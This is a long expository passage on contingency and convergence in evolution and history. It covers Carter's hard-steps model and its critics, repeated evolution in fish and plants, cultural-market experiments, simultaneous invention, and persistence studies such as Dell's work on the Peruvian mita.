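Classic examples of repeated evolution often involve close relatives, as Ord and Summers (2015) observe in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*. They share much of their genome and development, which can make them more likely to respond to selection in the same way. Sticklebacks, small fish that colonised many separate lakes from the sea, repeatedly lost the spines on their undersides through changes to the same gene, *Pitx1*. Close relatives also tend to live in similar ways, so they are more likely to face the same problem.

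A long list of convergences can therefore contain much less evidence than it seems to. Sticklebacks in thirty lakes provide thirty tests of how sticklebacks evolve in lakes, but only one test of whether a stickleback-like fish had to evolve. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times, but always in arthropods, so we can learn almost nothing from these cases about what would have happened if arthropods had died out early. A list would be more informative if it grouped cases by the inherited machinery they share and counted the lineages that did not converge.

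Relatedness doesn't always predict how similarly lineages evolve, though. Tobler and colleagues studied ten lineages of small fish that had independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulphide, a gas that stops cells from using oxygen. For each of the 45 pairs, they counted the genes whose activity in the gills had shifted in both lineages, compared with fish from ordinary water. The count ranged from 0 to 412, and the pair with the most shared shifts belonged to different genera. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate shared more shifts, but close relatives did not detectably share more than distant ones.

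The study covered only ten lineages, so it could have missed a modest effect of relatedness. There is also good reason to think relatedness might matter little here, because even after up to 40 million years of divergence, all these fish share the ancient machinery that hydrogen sulphide attacks and the equally ancient enzymes that break the chemical down. Results might differ in other organs. Some of the similarity could also be a direct response to the water, and would disappear if the fish lived elsewhere, though earlier work on one of the species suggests that most of the change is inherited.

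The fish also show the danger of explaining every difference by chance. Many of the mismatches followed differences between the springs. Anyone who classified the habitats simply as "sulphide springs" would have missed this and attributed the mismatches to chance.

In plants, the chemistry of a trait affects how often it evolves. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues suggest in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026) that a compound is more likely to evolve repeatedly if it has several uses, a simple structure, and a short route from chemicals that all plants make. Caffeine, which has evolved several times, fits this description. So do some cyanide-releasing defences, which are one or two steps from ordinary amino acids. Very few plants make the compounds behind the cancer drugs paclitaxel and vinblastine, whose production routes are long and intricate.

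Even complex traits can evolve repeatedly. C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and usually involves changes to the leaf's anatomy as well as its chemistry, has evolved at least 61 times. Scossa and colleagues don't fully explain why C4 recurs and paclitaxel does not. One plausible reason is that plants can assemble C4 largely from enzymes they already have.

How often a complex trait evolves is a separate question from how similar its genetic basis will be each time. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) studied the second question with simulations in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*. Each lineage had 50 genes that regulate development, and selection favoured activity levels that together produced a target set of traits. Requiring more traits leaves fewer combinations of activity levels that work. Many pairs of numbers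 add up to 10, for example, but only 6 and 4 also differ by 2. Similarly, a great many combinations of activity levels across the 50 genes can produce 10 required traits, but at most one can produce 50.

Lineages that started with different patterns of gene activity reached a simple target in different ways, but their patterns became alike when the target was complex. Biologists usually attribute the use of related genes in insect and vertebrate eyes to a simpler structure in the two groups' common ancestor. This result offers another explanation, that there may be few ways to build a complex organ with the genes available.

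The effect was weaker when Jiang and colleagues also let the genes' effects on the traits evolve, because lineages then had more ways to reach the same target. The lineages could start from different patterns of gene activity, but they all had the same 50 genes. A follower of Gould could accept the result and still argue that animals with a different set of regulatory genes might have found a different solution, or none.

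## Interpreting steps in the history of life that happened only once

Eyes evolved in many lineages, so biologists can compare their origins. They can't do this for some of the most important steps in the history of life, which seem to have happened only once. Orgogozo lists the difficulty of estimating how probable these steps were among four obstacles to predicting a replay of evolution. A single known origin is weak evidence that an innovation required great luck, although many biologists interpret such "singular events" that way. Vascular plants, which trees depend on, are one example. The evidence is even weaker when the biologists themselves would not exist without the innovation.

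The physicist Brandon Carter illustrated the problem with a mousetrap in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the thieves may be mice or rats. A mousetrap catches a mouse, but this is little evidence that mice are the thieves, because the trap could hardly have caught a rat. In the same way, anyone who asks how easily life begins must live on a planet where it did begin, whether that happens on most suitable planets or on one in a billion. We therefore can't infer the probability of a step that humans needed from its first occurrence.

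A second occurrence would be informative, because human existence did not depend on it. Suppose that a step has a 90 per cent chance of happening again if it is easy and a 1 per cent chance if it is hard. If it never happens again, the odds that it is hard rise by a factor of about ten (0.99 / 0.10). But if the first occurrence usually prevents others, even an easy step might have only a 5 per cent chance of happening again. The lack of a second occurrence would then raise the odds by a factor of only 1.04 (0.99 / 0.95), which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

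### Why hard steps tend to be evenly spaced

Carter hoped to learn more from the timing. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and he assumed the Sun would provide steady conditions for about 10 billion years, so humans appeared roughly halfway through that period. He thought this was a strange coincidence, because the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun are not directly related.

Carter considered how long intelligent observers would take to evolve on average if nothing interrupted the process. If the average were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. An average close to the Sun's lifetime would be another coincidence. He preferred the remaining possibility, that the average is far longer than the Sun's lifetime. In that case, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do usually need a large part of the available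 time.

In his model, the delay comes from a few hard steps, necessary steps whose expected waiting times are long compared with the time available. Easy steps drop out, because they happen soon enough anyway. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, and that once its turn comes, each has a small constant chance per unit of time, written λ₁ for the first step, λ₂ for the second and so on. The chance of completing them all by time t is approximately

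P(t) = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Doubling the time available doubles the chance of success if there is one hard step, but multiplies it by 32 if there are five.

The model also predicts when the steps will happen on planets that complete them all within a habitable period T. For any particular set of dates in the right order, the probability density is approximately λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, whatever the dates are. The steps therefore fall like n points scattered at random along a line of length T. Those points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of

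T / (n + 1).

That is the average wait for each step and the average time left after the last one. A step's difficulty affects how many planets complete it, but not how long it takes on the planets that succeed.

Suppose that one step takes 50 billion years on average and the next takes 500 billion. Both will happen within 5.5 billion years on only about 6 planets in 10,000. On those planets, each step takes about 1.8 billion years on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The economist Robin Hanson noticed this in 1998, as he recalls in *New Hard Steps Results*.

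### How many hard steps the dates suggest

Because half the Sun's lifetime is still to come, Carter concluded that there had been one hard step or perhaps two. Later climate models shortened the estimate of how long Earth will remain habitable. As the Sun brightens, land plants at least will probably die out between 1.0 and 1.9 billion years from now. The best fit is two or three steps if 1.9 billion years remain, and five if only about 0.9 billion remain. Carter had allowed for such a cut-off in 1983, and he argued for a larger number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

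All these estimates rest on a single date, the arrival of humans, so the evidence for them is weak. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) considers a planet where the last step comes 80 per cent of the way through the window. With n hard steps, the probability density of that timing is n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 for one step and about 2 for five. The timing is therefore only about twice as likely with five steps as with one. The paper concludes that even if Carter's model is right, there is no evidence that life's origin was slow or rare.

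The late arrival of humans isn't decisive evidence against a history with no hard steps either. Suppose evolution takes a fixed but unpredictable time between 0.1 and 100 billion years, which is as likely to be between 1 and 2 billion years as between 2 and 4 billion, and so on for every doubling. Among planets where evolution finishes within 5.5 billion years, about one in six would finish in the second half of that period, compared with 97 per cent if there were five hard steps. On these assumptions, the date favours five hard steps over none by less than six to one, which other evidence could easily outweigh.

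The model also creates a puzzle, because small stars burn much longer than the Sun. A planet that stayed habitable for 50 billion years would be about 60,000 times as likely to complete five hard steps as one that had 5.5 billion. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet lasts as long as 50 billion years. They suggest that humans are early because expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Alternatively, planets around small stars may not stay habitable for that long.

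### Comparing the prediction with the Earth's record

Carter suggested the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Other writers have proposed as many as ten hard steps. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) compared eight published lists and identified the five steps proposed most often. Complex cells, or eukaryotes, have a nucleus and make up all animals, plants and fungi.

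| Candidate | Lists that include it | A reason to doubt that it was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 of 8 | Life may have appeared soon after the Earth became habitable |
| Photosynthesis that produces oxygen | 5 of 8 | The first lineage to evolve it may have shut out rivals |
| Complex cells | 6 of 8 | Similar cells may have evolved and died out |
| Animals | 4 of 8 | At least four other living lineages have complex many-celled bodies |
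| Humans | 8 of 8 | Other animals use tools and solve problems |

Carter defined a hard step as one that is both necessary for the outcome and improbable in the time available. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler added that it must have happened only once and depend on many genes. They reasoned that a trait built by many genes would leave traces in any descendants that later lost it, so biologists would notice if it had evolved elsewhere. Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson added that hard steps should be evenly spaced in time.

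With five steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, the model predicts an average gap of about 0.9 billion years (5.5 / 6). Mills and colleagues calculate that the actual gaps average 0.84 billion years, with the shortest at 0.5 to 0.6 billion and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion. About a billion years of habitable time remain, which is also close to the predicted gap.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model predicts even spacing only on average. If five steps fell at random in 5.5 billion years, the standard deviation of each gap would be nearly 0.8 billion years. All four gaps between the steps would exceed 0.5 billion years only about one time in ten, so the steps in the record are more evenly spaced than the model would usually produce.

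One likely reason is that researchers choose events for the lists partly by how evenly they are spaced. For instance, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, notes that several of the usual "major transitions" in evolution happened before the first bacteria, and that such a cluster could contain at most one hard step. That is a reasonable application of the model, but a list drawn up this way is not independent support for it.

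The dates are also uncertain. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates for the common ancestor of living complex cells differ by at least 1.5 billion years. It also reports newly described microfossils from northern Australia that resemble complex cells and are hundreds of millions of years older than any previously known. If they are complex cells, the gaps between dates in the standard list will change.

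The mathematician David Aldous has shown that Hanson's result still holds when life can take many different paths and whichever step happens first determines the direction. Evenly spaced steps would therefore be just as likely in a history with many forks as in one with none, so we could not use them to tell whether the path mattered.

### How an easy step could look unique

Mills and colleagues set out three possible explanations for a step that appears to have happened only once. The step may have been improbable. It may have been likely, but the first lineage to take it prevented others from doing the same. Or it may have happened several times, but only one of the origins left a trace.

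In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found evidence for lost origins. Innovations that seem unique were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before the Cambrian, where the fossil record is poorest. He also looked at groups that had fairly recently evolved a repeated innovation, such as the tooth on the shell of some predatory sea snails. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out, and after a billion years nobody would know they had existed.

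An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how this could happen. Plants and algae photosynthesise with organelles (working parts of a cell) that descend from bacteria their ancestors took in more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic organelles from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Until biologists recognised this, they had long treated the older merger as unique. They know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, whereas the older merger led to more than 500,000 species of land plants alone. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out before the Cambrian, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed it.

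Watson accepts that a hard step happening twice would be "unlikely in the extreme", so *Paulinella* is good evidence that this merger was not a hard step. The merger isn't among the five usual candidates for hard steps, though, and the partners in the second merger had evolved for a further billion years. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij concluded that convergence has probably been frequent throughout the history of life. That conclusion goes beyond his data, because lost evidence makes a count of one unreliable but doesn't show that the true count was high.

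The other reason an easy step can look unique is incumbency, the advantage of arriving first. Suppose that an innovation would arise about once every 100 million years, and that the first lineage to acquire it fills the available niche within a million years. The chance that another lineage acquires it before the niche is full is about 1 per cent. Over 4 billion years, the innovation would arise about 40 times if the first lineage did not block later ones, but nearly always only once if it did.

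Bacteria may provide a real case. They evolved the ability to live on light twice, once using the pigment retinal and once using chlorophyll. Modelling by the biologists Burnetti and Ratcliff, which Mills and colleagues describe, suggests that one system uses light more efficiently and the other uses protein more efficiently. Neither could take over the whole niche, so both survived, but each could shut out newcomers of its own kind. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that people who infer that a trait is hard to evolve because it rarely evolved wrongly treat each lineage as an independent trial, when one lineage's success changes the odds for all the others.

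A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise, which the astrobiologists Schulze-Makuch and Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began in a world without free oxygen. Bacteria later added oxygen to the air, which would make a second origin much harder. Deep sediments and some waters have stayed free of oxygen, so it can't fully explain why life arose only once. But the many microbes there could consume the ingredients of any new life before it got started.

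Blocking is easier to propose than to demonstrate. Booth and Doolittle think that other lineages may have come close to evolving complex cells, but they call it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove all the others to extinction. The evidence for humans is more recent, but researchers still disagree about whether our species caused the Neanderthals to disappear.

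### Waiting for oxygen

If none of the five steps was improbable, something else must explain why humans took 4.5 billion years to appear. Mills and colleagues propose that each step could not happen until the planet became suitable for it. Their main evidence is the history of oxygen. The air held almost no oxygen until the Great Oxidation, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. It then held perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of today's amount for well over a billion years, and settled near the present level only about 400 million years ago.

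Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. By this measure, humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Carter found it hard to imagine why observers should arrive so much later than evolution required, but he assumed a constant environment.

Oxygen explains the other steps less well. Complex cells need at most 0.4 per cent of today's level, which was available from the Great Oxidation onwards. Some estimates put oxygen above the minimum for animals hundreds of millions of years before animals appear in the fossil record. In an experiment on yeast that grows in clusters, the clusters grew much larger with no oxygen and at 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen may therefore limit body size more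 than no oxygen does, which could explain the delay. But the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had beating hairs that could have moved water and oxygen through a cluster.

The origin of life and oxygen-producing photosynthesis came before there was any oxygen, so a wait for oxygen cannot explain their timing. Some researchers suggest that heat delayed this kind of photosynthesis. Chemical traces in ancient rocks and reconstructed ancient proteins suggest that early seas were hotter than 70 °C, about the limit for the bacteria that produce oxygen. Many climate modellers instead estimate 0 to 40 °C, and if they are right, heat did not cause the delay.

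Nearly all the oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if the evolution of photosynthesis was a hard step, the later steps still had to wait for an improbable event. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that a version of Carter's model would survive if the rise of oxygen was itself improbable.

Watson's answer is to combine the two accounts. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods after them in which the next step cannot yet happen. If these delays add up to D, the steps can fall only in the remaining T − D, and the average date of the last one becomes

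(nT + D) / (n + 1).

Watson takes T as about 5.7 billion years and D as about 1.5 billion. The formula then gives a time for the last step of 4.3 billion years with two hard steps and 4.65 billion with three. Humans appeared after about 4.55 billion years. Without the delays, four steps would fit best. Watson's preferred candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years.

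Observations of other planets could decide between the two accounts. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on old Earth-like planets, while Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find a living world with such air. If half of suitable planets had it, astronomers who searched ten would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding none. A single convincing detection would count heavily against Watson, because human existence doesn't depend on what happened on another planet. Non-living chemistry can also produce oxygen, so astronomers would want to find methane as well. The two gases react with each other, so something must keep replacing them if both are present. Astronomers can currently study the air of large gaseous planets most easily, so the test may take decades.

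On Earth, researchers could measure more precisely what each step required and check when those conditions first existed. If steps regularly came long after the conditions they required were in place, a lack of suitable conditions would not explain the delay.

### Which kinds of step can be forks

Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* by distinguishing four kinds of step. The last column of the table shows what would happen for each kind if the same planet started again many times.

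| Kind of step | What it involves | What replays would show |
|---|---|---|
| Enable | Some condition must change first | The step follows whenever the condition is met |
| Delay | A process must run for a roughly fixed time | The step comes at about the same date |
| Try-try | A search continues, with a constant chance of success | The date varies, and a hard step often fails to come in time |
| Try-once | The system falls into one of several states and stays there | Replays split into lasting groups |

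Carter's hard steps are try-try steps, while Mills and colleagues rely on enabling conditions and delays. Hanson grants that any one known step might have waited for the environment. But he can't see why, without hard try-try steps, the gaps between steps should be similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left. His objection is fair, since nothing in the history of oxygen requires such a pattern. But it depends on the pattern being real, and the evidence for that is a set of uncertain dates and a list of steps chosen partly for its even spacing.

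His other argument concerns the Great Filter, his name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to produce a civilisation visible across space. In 1998 he divided the route into nine steps, eight of which humanity has already passed. He estimates that such civilisations arise about once per million galaxies. If none of the past steps was hard, some very unlikely try-once step must explain this rarity, and it may still lie ahead. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) notes that if it does, humanity will probably die out. Mills and colleagues respond that most researchers who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky.

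Only a try-once step is a fork that locks in an outcome. With an enabling condition or a delay, every replay eventually reaches the same outcome. A hard try-try step can divide planets into those that succeed and those that run out of time, and an early success leaves more time for later steps. But failing to find a solution in one million years doesn't make it any harder to find in the next, so a planet that has failed so far can still succeed until its time runs out.

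In a try-once step, by contrast, the first result rules out the others. A planet's mass and its distance from its star are non-biological examples, because they are settled early and allow no second attempt. The genetic code would be a biological example if it froze by accident and other codes would have led to different outcomes.

The first lineage to take a step can block all others from taking it, which turns a try-try step, one that can be attempted repeatedly, into a try-once step. Whether this matters depends on how specifically the outcome is defined. If any lineage that evolved to live on light would have gone on to fill the air with oxygen, blocking determined only which lineage did it. But if half of the possible first lineages could never have led to oxygen production and would have blocked those that could, half of all replays would never produce oxygen-rich air. Bacteria evolved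 two systems for using light and neither drove out the other, which suggests that the real competition was less exclusive.

The timing of oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have been a real fork. Donoghue and colleagues describe a model by Horne and others in which an earlier start leads to a longer wait for the Great Oxidation. Photosynthesis needs phosphorus, which sinks into sediments with dead organisms and can't easily return until the air contains oxygen. If photosynthesis begins late, enough phosphorus has already built up to support rapid oxygen production. If it begins very early, the phosphorus stays in the sediments, and in some runs of the model the Great Oxidation never happens. Mills and colleagues instead expect photosynthesis to lead to oxygen-rich air given enough time. If Horne's model is right, a planet where photosynthesis evolves too early could end up never having animals.

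## Testing for forks in human history

Biologists can treat lizards on different islands as rough replays of evolution because a lizard on Jamaica can't copy one on Cuba. People constantly copy each other, and nearly all societies have been in direct or indirect contact for the past five centuries, so an institution found in twenty countries may have had a single origin.

People also plan ahead, which can free a society from a trap, as when Sweden switched to driving on the right. But planning can also create traps, because rulers who foresee an unwelcome change may act to prevent it.

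Natural selection has no clear counterpart in history either. A law may spread because people live better under it, because its supporters won a war, or because officials found it convenient. Without an agreed measure of fitness, we can't assume that a widespread institution is the best one available.

### Eight charts for the same 48 songs

Sociologists have rerun one small kind of history. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their downloads measured each song's quality, in the limited sense of how often people like these chose it when they couldn't see what others had chosen.

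The other visitors also saw how often earlier visitors in their own "world" had downloaded each song. Each of the eight worlds started with every count at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first version the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded came first, which made popularity harder to ignore.

In both versions, the hits were bigger when people could see the counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world. Ranking the songs strengthened both effects. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, was 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

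The worlds might not have stayed so different. Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the download ranking in each half with the ranking by quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. These are the average correlations across the eight worlds.

| Version | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if people had chosen alone |
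|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Fifteen of the 16 worlds moved towards the quality ranking. Salganik and colleagues had thought more participants would probably not have changed their results much, but they measured total downloads, which include all the early choices. The correction was less complete in the ranked version, where influence was stronger.

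Van de Rijt explains the drift with a simple condition. A worse option can keep its lead only if the chance that the next person chooses it is at least as large as its share so far. Suppose that 15 per cent of people would choose option A on their own, but by luck 95 per cent of the first people chose it. If the next person gives equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, the chance that they choose A is

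½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.55.

That is well below 0.95, so A's share falls. It keeps falling towards 0.15, the only share at which the next person's chance of choosing A equals the share. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, the chance always equals the share, so the share has no tendency to return to an earlier value after an early accident.

The best songs recovered even when researchers lied about their popularity. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking partway through a similar experiment, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But when van de Rijt compared the pairs of songs whose counts had been swapped, the better song was always regaining ground. He then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, and the better option eventually took the lead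 in all seven.

These results apply to cases where people only learn from an option's popularity or feel mild pressure to follow it. A song doesn't become more useful when other people download it, the way a keyboard layout does when employers adopt it. Van de Rijt also excludes cases where people punish dissenters or where unpopular options are hard to find. Many of the forks that interest historians involve at least one of these complications.

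### How ten early answers can set a party line

Political opinions might be easier to tip than musical tastes, because people care which side they are on. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They divided the participants among ten worlds. In eight, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and in the other two they could not.

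Without that information, the average gap between the parties was 8 to 10 percentage points, depending on how strongly people identified with their party. With it, the gap was 21 to 29 points. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Someone who saw only one world might have explained its divisions by the parties' deepest values, and would have been able to explain the opposite divisions equally well.

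The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The party gap among them correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence, which reflects what people already thought, predicted the later gap much less well. The paper reports that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

A second experiment, with 2,310 people, reversed that order. Participants could win $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement, and they first had to choose a reason for the pattern so far. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but it seems to have made people think harder about the statements. The outcome now correlated at 0.69 with prior opinion and at only 0.42 with the first ten answers. The outcomes for the same 20 statements were therefore more contingent when people took more notice of each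 other.

Unlike the song charts, these worlds showed no sign of converging, partly because of the experiment's design. Participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so one person who went against their party usually did not change what the next person saw. The researchers had also chosen statements on which people had few settled views. The results are good evidence that new issues can become partisan by accident, but not that long-standing disputes over religion or abortion did.

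### Farming, cities and writing on separate continents

Nobody can rerun the rise of civilisation as an experiment, but parts of it happened more than once. People began to grow crops independently in at least six regions: south-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico and Central America, the Andes, and eastern North America. Viewed broadly, farming therefore looks like a strong case of convergence.

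The dates suggest that these starts had a common cause. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, yet all six starts fall within the last 12,000 years or so, after the last ice age. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that ice-age climates were too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. If they are right, a stable climate made farming possible, as oxygen did for large animals. The six cases are then good evidence about what people tend to do in such a climate, but no evidence about whether they would have farmed without it. Even in that climate, some peoples didn't take up farming. Dense populations in much of California, for example, lived on acorns and fish.

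The Americas are the best replay of what followed. People arrived there at least 15,000 years ago, before farming began anywhere, and had almost no further contact with Eurasia until 1492. When Spanish soldiers reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1519, they found kings, priests, tax collectors, law courts and a huge market, nearly all of which they could recognise. This is strong evidence that large farming societies tend to develop certain institutions, although it comes from only two largely separate histories, and both involved the same species.

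The resemblance is weaker in the details. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures, but nobody there used wheeled transport, probably because there were no large animals to pull it. The Incas governed perhaps ten million people without any known script that recorded speech, and kept their accounts on knotted cords called khipu. A large state needs some way of keeping records, but evidently not writing in the usual sense.

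Writing arose independently at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico. Egypt may be a fourth case, but its script appeared at about the same time as Mesopotamia's, and the two regions traded. Even a rumour of Mesopotamian writing could have given Egyptians the idea. In the early nineteenth century Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English, knew that white settlers could put speech on paper, and he devised his own complete set of signs for his language. An archaeologist who found only the signs could easily count them as a separate origin of writing, even though Sequoyah got the idea from the settlers.

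### What simultaneous inventions show

Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. In 1961 Robert Merton reported on 264, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is normal in science, and that many discoveries that appear to have been made only once would have been made again if news of the first had not spread so quickly.

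A list of simultaneous discoveries is weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 184 apples would have two takers and 61 would have three, which is close to Merton's counts. But 368 would have only one taker, and another 368 would have none. Price chose the numbers to fit, and his model predicts too few discoveries with six or more claimants. It still shows that hundreds of simultaneous discoveries could occur in a period when people missed more than a third of what they could have found.

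The discoverers are also less independent than they look. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds (2020) studied US Patent Office disputes between separate inventors who had claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. The rivals were 1.4 to 4 times as likely as comparable pairs of inventors to live in the same area. They had probably drawn on the same local knowledge. Bell and Gray both worked on telegraphs, so their near-simultaneous claims to the telephone suggest that it was likely to be invented once telegraphy existed, but don't show how likely telegraphy itself was.

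Simultaneous discovery undermines the belief that a particular person was indispensable. Without Alexander Graham Bell, Americans would probably still have had telephones within a few years. Individuals may still affect the details. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, but their notations differed, and British mathematicians kept using Newton's clumsier one for about a century.

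### A forced-labour border in Peru

Economists have looked for forks differently, by tracing present differences between places to events long ago. *Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) counted 75 such articles published in ten leading economics journals since 2001. One of the best known is *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010).

The mita was a system of forced labour that Spain imposed in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared places just inside the mita's boundary with places just outside it, rather than all of these communities with the rest of Peru, because the communities might have been poorer even without the mita. According to MIT News, people on both sides of the stretch she chose grow the same crops and have the same ethnic make-up.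 If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a sudden difference in living standards there is probably due to the mita.

Almost two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower on the mita side, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher. Dell suggested that this gap arose because Spanish officials discouraged large estates inside the boundary, where landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, powerful landowners could later press the government for roads. Former mita districts still have poorer road connections, and more of their people are subsistence farmers.

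The main criticism of such studies is that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a thousand households in ten valleys may provide not much more information than ten households would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) illustrate the problem by giving 250 imaginary towns a "historical" value and a "modern" value from two unrelated random patterns, each of which gave nearby towns similar values. A standard test should find a significant link between the two about 5 per cent of the time, but it found one 38 per cent of the time.

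They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. After they allowed for broad geographical trends and for the similarity of neighbours, only two of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For the result they took from Dell, the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance was originally about 0.001. It rose to 0.32 when they added a simple geographical trend, and to 0.19 when they used their full method. Kelly's earlier paper, *Understanding Persistence*, had found that controls for such trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

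Conley and Kelly say they haven't disproved any individual study. Their method usually groups the data into only four large regions, so even a real effect must be strong and consistent to pass. They conclude that with the available data "we just cannot tell" whether the legacies of history are overwhelming or trivial. That seems right for many of the studies. Their critique is less damaging to Dell's study, which also has a sharp boundary and a documented mechanism, although the size of her effect now looks much less certain.

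Defenders have replied mainly to the earlier versions of this criticism. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, questioned the validity of those versions and concluded that persistence is real. He accepted, though, that researchers often credit the wrong cause or search the data until something looks significant, and he wanted more work on mechanisms and on when persistence breaks down. A separate review, *Persistence* (2023), reran seven studies of how events and values affect people's descendants, and found "moderate evidence" of long-term effects. The review appears on the website of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book by the philosopher William MacAskill.

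Cases where the effects faded are just as informative, but researchers trying to explain present differences have little reason to study them. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein examined Japanese cities that American bombing had devastated in the Second World War. Most returned to their former rank by size within about 15 years. The bombing had destroyed buildings, but the harbours, flat land and other reasons for living there remained. In Peru, by contrast, a lack of roads could keep a district poor long after its men stopped being sent to the mines.

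### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Slavery was legal in most large societies for most of recorded history, and now no country permits it. MacAskill argues that this change was contingent, and he relies heavily on *Moral Capital* (2006), by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. Brown points out that many people in eighteenth-century Britain disliked slavery, but few did anything about it. The American Revolution changed that, because British and American writers accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to demonstrate virtue. The war also removed the North American slaveholders from the empire, where they could have joined Caribbean planters in defending slavery. A small network of campaigners, many of them Quakers, then turned a common sentiment into a mass movement.

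The opposing view is that economic change made abolition likely. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery when its Caribbean colonies were declining and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. The simple form of this argument has not held up well. In 1977 Seymour Drescher showed that the slave colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it also agreed to pay the owners £20 million, around 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, which would be odd if slavery were already failing as a business.

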